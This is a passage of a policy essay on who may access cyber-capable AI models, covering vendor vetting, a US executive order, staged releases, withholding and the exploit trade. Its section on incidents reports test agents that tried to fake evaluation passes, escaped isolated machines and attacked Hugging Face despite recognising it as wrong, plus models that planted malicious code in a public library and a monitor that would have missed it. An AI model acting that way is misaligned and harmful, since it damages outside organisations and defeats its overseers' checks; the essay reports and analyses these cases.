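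They also compete with some of the firms they vet. Anthropic began running its own code scanner on Mythos in August. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in force in early October let other companies register interest in selling scanners built on its less restricted models, but not yet apply. Applications for defensive products have since opened. One innocent explanation for the delay is that Anthropic can supervise its own scanner more easily than another company's, and was already working with chosen partners on Mythos products. But a company that wanted to hold back competitors could give the same explanation, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

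Anthropic's first Glasswing partners included Google, a direct rival in AI, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Anthropic would have been unlikely to choose them if it were restricting access simply to protect its market. Firms can also apply to more than one seller, which limits each seller's power, although this gives a dishonest buyer more chances to be approved.

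Published criteria make favouritism easier to detect. Anthropic's are the most detailed, with lists of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access. In October it also gave reasons it might refuse an applicant, including a risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. It said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's stated factors are vaguer. One is the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a small start-up meets that standard.

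In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's checks to those that banks run on customers. A bank learns a customer's normal activity so that it can notice anything unusual, and it looks harder at risky customers. Helton wonders whether Anthropic's aim is safety or protection from lawsuits. The comparison also suggests that Anthropic's checks lack outside enforcement, since banks make theirs under laws that regulators enforce, while an AI company writes its own rules and judges its own compliance.

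### Who still gets left out

The complaint that vetting favours big companies was stronger in April than it is now. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. They can also apply for Daybreak Blue. Neither company accepts individual applications for the tiers meant for exploit development, so independent researchers who need to prove that a flaw is dangerous may still be unable to get the access they need. A new testing firm may have to wait a year before it qualifies for Red Team Access, unless it has an accreditation or similar proof.

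For defenders without specialist staff, results may be more useful than access to a model. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models, and has started a programme that sends engineers to operators of power, water and transport systems. In August it set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These measures partly address the complaint of maintainers who cannot afford the best tools. But the credits pay only for use of the model, and curl's lead developer and the open-source foundations most needed help paying volunteers to review what it produces.

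A seller could also judge applicants by the people they protect. A volunteer who maintains a small software library used in thousands of products may matter more than a large retailer with its own security department. Under the theory of differential access, the volunteer would come first, but a test based on certificates and company records may favour the retailer.

### Proof of identity is not proof of permission

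Vetting would have a more basic weakness even if every applicant told the truth about who they were. Suppose the security firm passes all of Anthropic's checks and is allowed to test the booking program. Six months later, one of its employees points the model at another company's server. The firm is still genuine and the employee still works there, but the server's owner hasn't given permission, and no one can tell that from the commands.

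Both OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to have permission. In-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. They make this promise when they apply, so it doesn't prove that a particular test has approval.

Supporters of vetting can reply that an employee whose name is on the account risks dismissal and prosecution for breaking the promise, and that stored records would help investigators show what happened. Those risks will deter many people with a career to lose, but they are less likely to stop a spy working under a real identity or a thief using a stolen account. The customer's AI agent could also go beyond its instructions when nobody intended harm. OpenAI itself warns that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misbehaviour as well as misuse.

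Sellers could narrow this gap by checking targets as well as people. OpenAI already advises customers to specify which systems an agent may touch and to enforce those limits with software settings, and it could require this before allowing attacks on live systems. Sellers could also ask for technical proof that a client controls the target. Anthropic makes customers who use Claude through an outside cloud provider run a command to show that they administer the account they are linking. A client could prove control of a server in a similar way before the model attacked it. This would not help when a tester examines code on their own computer, because there is no live system to protect, but it would help with attacks on live systems, where a seller most needs to know that the owner has agreed.

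### Five questions for a fairer scheme

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, has published a proposal for public rules on who gets early access to such models. Its four authors work for Comcast, a telecoms company that would itself have reason to want early access, but the tests they propose apply to everybody. They model their idea on coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Before that practice developed, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning and companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed. Shared rules gave companies time to make repairs and gave researchers some protection. The authors ask five questions of any access scheme:

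1. Who is eligible?
2. What must participants do in return?
3. In what order do different groups get access?
4. Who brings the parties together and coordinates them?
5. Who defines the rules, and what happens to those who break them?

The paper argues that eligibility criteria should be based on risk and that applicants should be able to see them. Anthropic comes closest because it publishes detailed evidence requirements. Google names the sectors it prioritises, and OpenAI describes general factors. None of the three companies shows applicants how it weighs one organisation against another.

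The schemes have stricter requirements for participants' security than for sharing what they learn. Aspen Digital proposes that participants pass on what they learn to others in their industry. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported in May that Glasswing partners could share findings and tools with outsiders at their own discretion. That permission helps, but a company could still keep a useful lesson to itself.

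The best feature of these schemes is the order in which they grant access, because each company can learn from its first customers before it admits more. Anthropic began with makers of critical software and later admitted individual researchers to a lower tier. Google started with governments and essential services, and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to some of the organisations it had already approved for Red.

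The rules for vetted customers are more specific about what customers may do than about punishment. At Anthropic, a Red Team customer that exceeds its limit on users loses access to all of its workspaces until it is back within the limit, and serving outside customers without approval is grounds for removal. The company decides most other misconduct case by case. That lets it act quickly against a new kind of abuse, but an innocent customer cannot know in advance what might make it lose access.

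Coordination is the weakest point, because each company runs its own scheme. Aspen Digital suggests coordinating through groups where American officials and infrastructure companies already meet, and thinks this would need no new licensing system. Such a group could notice, for example, if all three sellers had overlooked the makers of equipment for water plants, which no single seller is well placed to see. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. For now, the closest thing to an outside check is the review that Anthropic and the US government jointly conduct of every new applicant to the company's top tier.

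## The case for letting governments choose the buyers

American officials already have a say over a few customers through the joint review for Anthropic's top tier. People who want governments to choose the buyers would give officials a say over all sales of the strongest cyber models. Officials could draw up the customer list with the seller or, more strictly, require the seller to get a licence, as arms exporters must.

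### What a government can weigh

A seller judges applicants mostly by their paperwork. Suppose a small security firm meets every published requirement for buying exploit tools, but an intelligence service knows that the firm's owner works for a foreign military. The service might not be able to tell the seller why it objects, because that could expose an informant. If the government chose the buyers, it could still keep the firm off the list of approved buyers. And if officials saw the applications to every seller, they could stop a firm that failed Anthropic's checks from going to OpenAI instead.

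A government also has different incentives from the seller. The seller earns money from each customer, but if a customer used the model to attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on the hospital, its patients and taxpayers. Officials answer both to the people an attack might hurt and to those who need the model for defence. They can also take up questions a company has little reason to consider, such as whether the operator of an ally's power grid should get access before an American retailer.

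Governments already license arms exports, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced AI to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and goods with military uses. But those controls mainly concern sales abroad, so reviewing a company's customers at home goes further than these precedents.

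*Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Ferren and Nguyen, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, offers a qualified defence of shared control. Nguyen thinks AI companies see extreme dangers everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which ones call for action. Security officials have that experience but often can't tell a new technical threat from a familiar one. If Nguyen is right, officials and companies should decide together.

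Some critics of the Trump administration accept part of this case. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls a security review before release reasonable in principle. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, grants that a president may need to act against a dangerous model. These critics mostly object to how the administration uses the power.

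### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump nearly issued an order with a 90-day review of new models, then pulled it over fears that the delay would hurt American companies in their competition with China, as Ferren recounts. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the review to 30 days. Its text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For a company with a new model, the process has four steps:

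1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, leads a classified test of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, its director decides which of them are "covered frontier models".
2. The company may ask, while still developing a model, whether it will be covered.
3. If so, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The terms of access have to protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
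4. The company and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though several news reports describe them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on the partners-only stage that follows and never defines a trusted partner. A company and the government could agree to restrict a model to those partners permanently.

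The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. It is supposed to keep them from all scanning the same code, check that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first, and help distribute the patches. Sellers' own schemes are most likely to miss defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Another clause directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help these organizations get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

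Ferren doubts that the government can do all this after substantially cutting its cybersecurity workforce. Ferren suggests that the Treasury may have received the job because it is one of the few departments with enough capacity left. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Finally, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause covers only the section on model releases, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Like most executive orders, this one also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company left off a partner list would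 need some other law to sue under.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government got involved in choosing customers before the order's framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

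OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that officials saw the list. But according to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI said it sent names and the government gave feedback. None of these accounts states whether officials rejected any company.

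Over the next two weeks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

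The review was quick, and the public waited only 13 days. Outsiders can't judge whether it was fair or understandable without knowing what officials asked for. It is also hard to say what the delay achieved. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and its testing continued during the preview. Some of the changes may have made the model safer, but nobody has published a comparison of the model before and after them.

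OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. The company said it had agreed to the process because doing so looked like the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

### A framework that stayed secret

The administration finished the framework by its deadline in early August and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the NSA's test and its threshold, but not the framework itself. Asked about this, a White House official replied "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

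Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. During the government's 30 days, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials could help choose who gets GPT-6 Cyber, but they would have no say over who downloads an open-weight rival, because the framework excludes open-weight models.

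The White House did not let the companies at the meeting take home a copy of the document, scan it or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). Firms that were not invited know even less, and some may stay out of a voluntary scheme whose terms they have never seen, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports.

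On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that some passages may need to stay secret, but argue that sharing the rules with only the largest companies helps those companies entrench themselves. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

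### Licensing in fact

Critics argue that the administration now runs a licensing system without a law authorizing it. Conner, who wrote both the *Lawfare* article and the Center for American Progress paper, admits that no single step amounts to licensing, so the argument rests on the sequence of events. In June the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch it had not wanted, and it opened access to the public only after officials were satisfied. Any company that later gets a "voluntary" request knows that the government might force its models off the market if it refuses.

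An applicant for a normal licence can read the criteria, expect a decision by a set date, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns clients that they will have little ability to challenge a finding that their model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard.

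Customers are worse off than developers. OpenAI could send experts to Washington and negotiate, but a hospital left off a partner list might never learn that officials had considered it. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

When officials decide in secret, they can also easily punish opponents or reward friends. Conner imagines them giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family goes ahead. Conner offers no evidence that officials have chosen a customer for political reasons, but the administration's treatment of Anthropic gives the worry some basis. In February, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the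 Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Officials may have had good security reasons for restricting Anthropic's models in June, but outsiders can't rule out that they acted on a grudge.

Just Security gives more weight to the danger that the biggest companies might like this arrangement. In its view, firms with good access to the White House can help write the rules, call their preferred customers trusted partners and exclude smaller rivals, so secrecy benefits them as well as officials. It notes that another law firm was already advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection.

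### The administration's reply

The administration denies that it licenses anything. When news spread in July that it had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed to the disclaimer in the order and said all testing and meetings were voluntary.

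This is true of the order, which sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Whether it is true in practice depends on what would happen to a company that refused, and OpenAI did not refuse. OpenAI may also have cooperated for its own reasons, such as free testing by government experts or protection from political blame if something went wrong. Still, Altman's memo and the Anthropic case two weeks earlier make it hard to believe that OpenAI felt free to refuse. For the largest American developers, the request worked much like a licence condition that lasted 13 days.

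Supporters can also argue that an informal process can keep up with models that improve within months, while a detailed rule might be out of date before it took effect. Nguyen argues that only the companies can see what their newest models do, and that the framework lets officials examine a model before anyone else gets it. A company is likely to reveal more to a partner than to a regulator looking for violations.

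There is also a case for secrecy, because a published test would let developers train a model to score just below the threshold, and might tell foreign spies which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. De Mooy answers this argument well by pointing to American export rules, which for decades have published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Officials could likewise name the abilities that trigger a review, the maximum delay and the grounds for choosing partners without revealing the test questions.

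The need for a fast review does not justify the secrecy either. De Mooy proposes a deadline after which a company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave written reasons. This would keep reviews fast and make it harder for officials to prolong them indefinitely.

The government's conflict of interest is harder to fix. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use the same models it judges to be dangerous. Publishing the criteria would expose some decisions that favoured the agency's own interests, but it would not remove the conflict.

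### Who could refuse a sale

Writing this power into law would answer many of these objections, but the proposals differ on whether anyone could refuse a sale and on what grounds.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let the government block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares this to the inspections that aircraft must pass. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei proposed that the government also be able to block risky training, which would stop a dangerous model before it was ready to sell.

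A weaker approach requires testing but gives the tester no veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one such plan, under which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model. If CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would offer little protection.

| Proposal | Who could refuse | On what showing |
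|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody could block a release; officials help select early customers | None stated |
| Anthropic, June | Government, over deployment | Significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Amodei, November | Government, over training as well | Risk from the training itself |
| Plan reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Nobody at the testing agency | A bad result alone would not stop release |
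| Center for American Progress | President, temporarily | Left to Congress, with disclosure and court review |

The main bills in Congress have focused on inspection and disclosure. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy describes as combining transparency rules, independent audits and security tests. The draft would also write CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the pair introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit might give officials a reason to object to a sale, but it does not determine who may buy.

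Most of these proposals regulate the model and let the seller choose the customers. That makes sense for a general model on public sale, where one decision covers everyone. It works less well for GPT-6 Cyber, which can be safe with a browser maker and dangerous with a front company. If officials had power only over the model, they would have to block it for both or let the seller choose. A narrower power to veto named customers, on evidence that a court could review in private, would use what governments know best without requiring them to approve every hospital and software firm.

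### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act also regulates the model more than the buyer. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is far cruder than the NSA's hacking test, but companies can calculate it themselves. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines that the company may challenge at the EU's Court of Justice. The Act therefore provides the published threshold and the route to a court that the American framework lacks, but it does not create a list of approved customers for hacking tools.

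Britain relies more on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute cannot license a model or veto a customer. Its influence comes from what it finds and from developers' willingness to cooperate.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American, so the US government can allow or block sales to European and British buyers before those buyers' own governments have a say. People briefed on the August framework could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

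## The case for not selling

Whether an AI company sells widely, vets its customers or lets a government choose them, someone outside the company ends up running a model that writes working exploits. Those who favor withholding such models argue that no way of choosing customers makes this safe enough, at least for now.

One reason not to sell is that the damage can be permanent. A seller can close a customer's account, but it can't take back an exploit the customer has saved or patient records a thief has copied. Waiting too long is easier to correct, because the company can still start selling.

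Exploit writing is the ability most worth restricting, because its difficulty has protected many flawed systems. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* estimates that attackers have historically used only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws. Experts needed a lot of time to turn a flaw into an attack, but the AI model Mythos may do it within minutes or hours.

Sellers also have a financial reason to keep adding customers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and has made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing for share offerings that could break records. A seller that approves a customer carelessly is certain to gain revenue,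 and any harm that results would fall mostly on strangers.

### Three versions

The strictest position is that companies should not sell exploit-writing AI to anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI that can write exploits for software flaws, but they have moved towards the strict position on attacks against cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), they said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no date for lifting these limits.

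A milder version of not selling these systems is to sell only their findings and patches, roughly as Anthropic has done with Mythos 5 for most of its business customers since August.

The third version is to wait until some condition is met. Anthropic took this position on Mythos in April, when it made general release depend on better safeguards. A company could also hold a model back until the makers of important software have used it to patch their products.

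### Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic wanted safeguards that would detect and block the model's most dangerous answers. About 50 organisations got access in the meantime.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on just one partner could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. It also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools.

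In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. Yet by 12 June, when the Commerce Department intervened, the company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Anthropic may have finished the work in those ten days, but it both set the condition and decided when it had met it.

By October individual researchers could apply for Mythos 5.1 on an ordinary paid plan, with most attack work still blocked. Anthropic kept to its April decision in the sense that it never put the unfiltered model on general sale. Still, in six months the programme had gone from about 50 chosen organisations to open applications, as a sceptic about customer lists would have predicted. Commercial pressure is only one possible explanation, because Anthropic had said from early on that many more defenders would need the model. The US government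 resisted expansion, and reportedly fought a plan in the spring to add 70 organisations.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Days later it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated one level below critical. It also let firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into their own security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

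The delay was short. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported Astra's release on 4 September, about a month after the pause. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers that included the US government, and declined to name the companies in the group. Two months later it began selling GPT-6 Cyber, which it built on Astra.

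An OpenAI spokesperson attributed Astra's weeks of delay partly to extra safety work and partly to a pause after an accident in July, when the company's own test agents broke into Hugging Face. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those figures compare two different models, so they can't show how much the delay improved Astra.

### The dispute over cryptography

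Anthropic at first published its code-breaking results. In July it described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) said neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal. The world is replacing its old encryption with post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, so it can still drop a weak candidate easily.

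The next discoveries were more serious. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic, staff at each company were testing unreleased models when they discovered mathematical flaws in encryption that the internet relies on. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

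The NSA then asked the companies to pause this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports the same request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites an essay by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and opposes slowing such research.

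*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser accepts that researchers may need to keep a dangerous discovery quiet while others prepare for it, but she distinguishes this from slowing the discoveries themselves. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

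Her distinction leaves room for a company to keep looking for weaknesses, and to warn the people who must repair them, without selling the same ability to customers. Withholding the product would hurt outside cryptographers, who have done much of the testing that made today's encryption trustworthy and would have to continue without the best tools. The NSA may restrict them further. According to Geo News, it is considering security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do.

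Lovelace, a critic of the AI companies, objects that they raced to solve hard problems and left everyone else to deal with the consequences. The companies point out that the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else could have found them, but the discovery brought forward the deadline for replacing encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own in several years, and now aim for the first half of 2027. Hospitals and banks face a similar rush, and they had no say in whether anyone should do the research.

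### When the customer does nothing wrong

Careful vetting can keep out dishonest buyers, but an honest buyer can still lose control of the product. The break-in at Hugging Face began as an ordinary test in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could write exploits. It ran the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, without the full safeguards that customers get, on machines it believed were isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and set up a message board to share what they found.

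Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), later examined the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fake a pass. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most joined in anyway. The attack gained them nothing because the scoring was simpler than they had assumed.

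The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say that, except where noted, it cut nothing else important to their conclusions. According to OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, nine days after the agents had begun running commands there.

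The news led Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. Anthropic described the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and judged them closer to operational failures than to model failures. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

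That judgement changed in September, when a longer analysis led Anthropic to conclude that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because a fictional target had the same name.

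Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything, but a Red Team customer buys the model to carry out attacks. In one recreation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to approved customers, still did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic warns that uncertainty about the test makes the 30% hard to interpret.

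Suppose the security firm tells its agent to break into a test copy of the dental booking program, but the copy is offline. The agent might find a real clinic with a similar name and attack that instead. The clinic's patients would then lose their records, even though the firm had passed every identity check and had permission for its test.

Enforced limits on which systems an agent may access, as OpenAI already recommends, make this less likely. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitoring can fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors,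 which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

These findings support selling the models only inside a controlled service. They don't show that all sales are too dangerous, because both companies ran their tests without the protections that normally come with their products. But cyber customers pay to have some of those protections removed, and may replace the rest with their own software. Customers would also have to watch the agents closely. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, and a small testing firm is unlikely to have better monitoring.

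### What withholding costs defenders

Waiting can also cause permanent harm, because a hospital can't get back records it loses through a flaw a model could have found. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years" (*OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the signatories sell these tools, but Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws with Mythos, which suggests that the benefit is real.

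Selling only findings and patches would preserve much of this benefit. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find the 81 serious Firefox flaws, so Mozilla did not have to run the model itself. Anthropic said in June that the main bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. Selling exploit-writing models to more customers would do little to ease that bottleneck, except where a working exploit helps a team decide what to fix first.

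Testers of live networks would lose more, because a list of flaws in a bank's code doesn't show whether an intruder could get from a receptionist's computer to the payment system. The developer could run such tests itself, but hardly for hundreds of thousands of organisations, many of which would not want an AI company inside their networks. According to Just Security, organisations without access may move to services run by a few large companies that have it. They would probably be safer there, but a failure at one of those companies would affect far more people.

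General models have most of the same ability, so a permanent ban would also force their developers to rely on filters or stop selling them.

### When rivals keep selling

About a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, so anyone Anthropic had turned away could apply to OpenAI instead. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

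If one company permanently refuses to sell, its refusal stops keeping the ability from attackers once rivals offer something equally capable. The company also loses the income and the chance to check customers itself. This is a strong objection to a permanent refusal, but a weaker one to a temporary refusal by whichever company is ahead, because even a short lead gives defenders time to install patches. A company that withholds a model should therefore tie its release to progress on patching as well as to its own safeguards.

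A company loses less by holding back if its competitors do too. The NSA made its request to several American companies, so a company that paused did not simply leave the work to its nearest competitors. But foreign developers could continue. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and for this reason he expects the NSA's effort to fail.

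## How sellers of exploits and spyware have chosen and controlled their customers

Exploit brokers and spyware makers sold hacking tools to selected customers long before AI companies did, and many promised to sell only to responsible governments. Their record of keeping those promises helps show whether vetting works. The comparison is limited because a broker hands over a copy of the exploit, while an AI company normally keeps the model on its own servers, where customers use it.

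### From the finder to the spy agency

A researcher who discovers how to take over an iPhone with a text message can report the flaw to Apple, which may pay a reward. The researcher can also sell an exploit to a government that wants to read suspects' messages. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* points out that many governments buy such tools because they lack the staff to build them. But a researcher who doesn't know anyone in government will probably need a broker.

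Brokers also sell exploits to other brokers, and the price rises along the way. DeSombre Bernsen, who studies the trade, told Lawfare that a researcher who sells through middlemen may not know who will use the exploit. The first broker may not know either, so a broker's promise to sell only to responsible governments may cover only the first sale.

According to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), customers generally have to buy an exploit before they can inspect it, because a buyer who saw the code could copy it without paying. The software's maker might also fix the flaw the day after the sale. Buyers reduce both risks by spreading out the payments. In 2013, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team agreed to pay a Russian researcher $45,000 in three instalments for an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player. Contracts like this often let the buyer stop paying if a patch comes out. The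 seller then has a financial reason to keep the flaw secret, and the buyer wants it kept secret so that the exploit keeps working.

Buyers pay more for an exclusive exploit, which the seller promises not to sell to anyone else, but they have no good way to check that the seller keeps this promise. Even if the seller keeps it, an AI model might find the same flaw for somebody else at any time. D'Antoine proposes calling an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker doesn't know about it yet, but AI models search the software so heavily that the exploit probably won't stay unknown for long.

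### What an exploit costs

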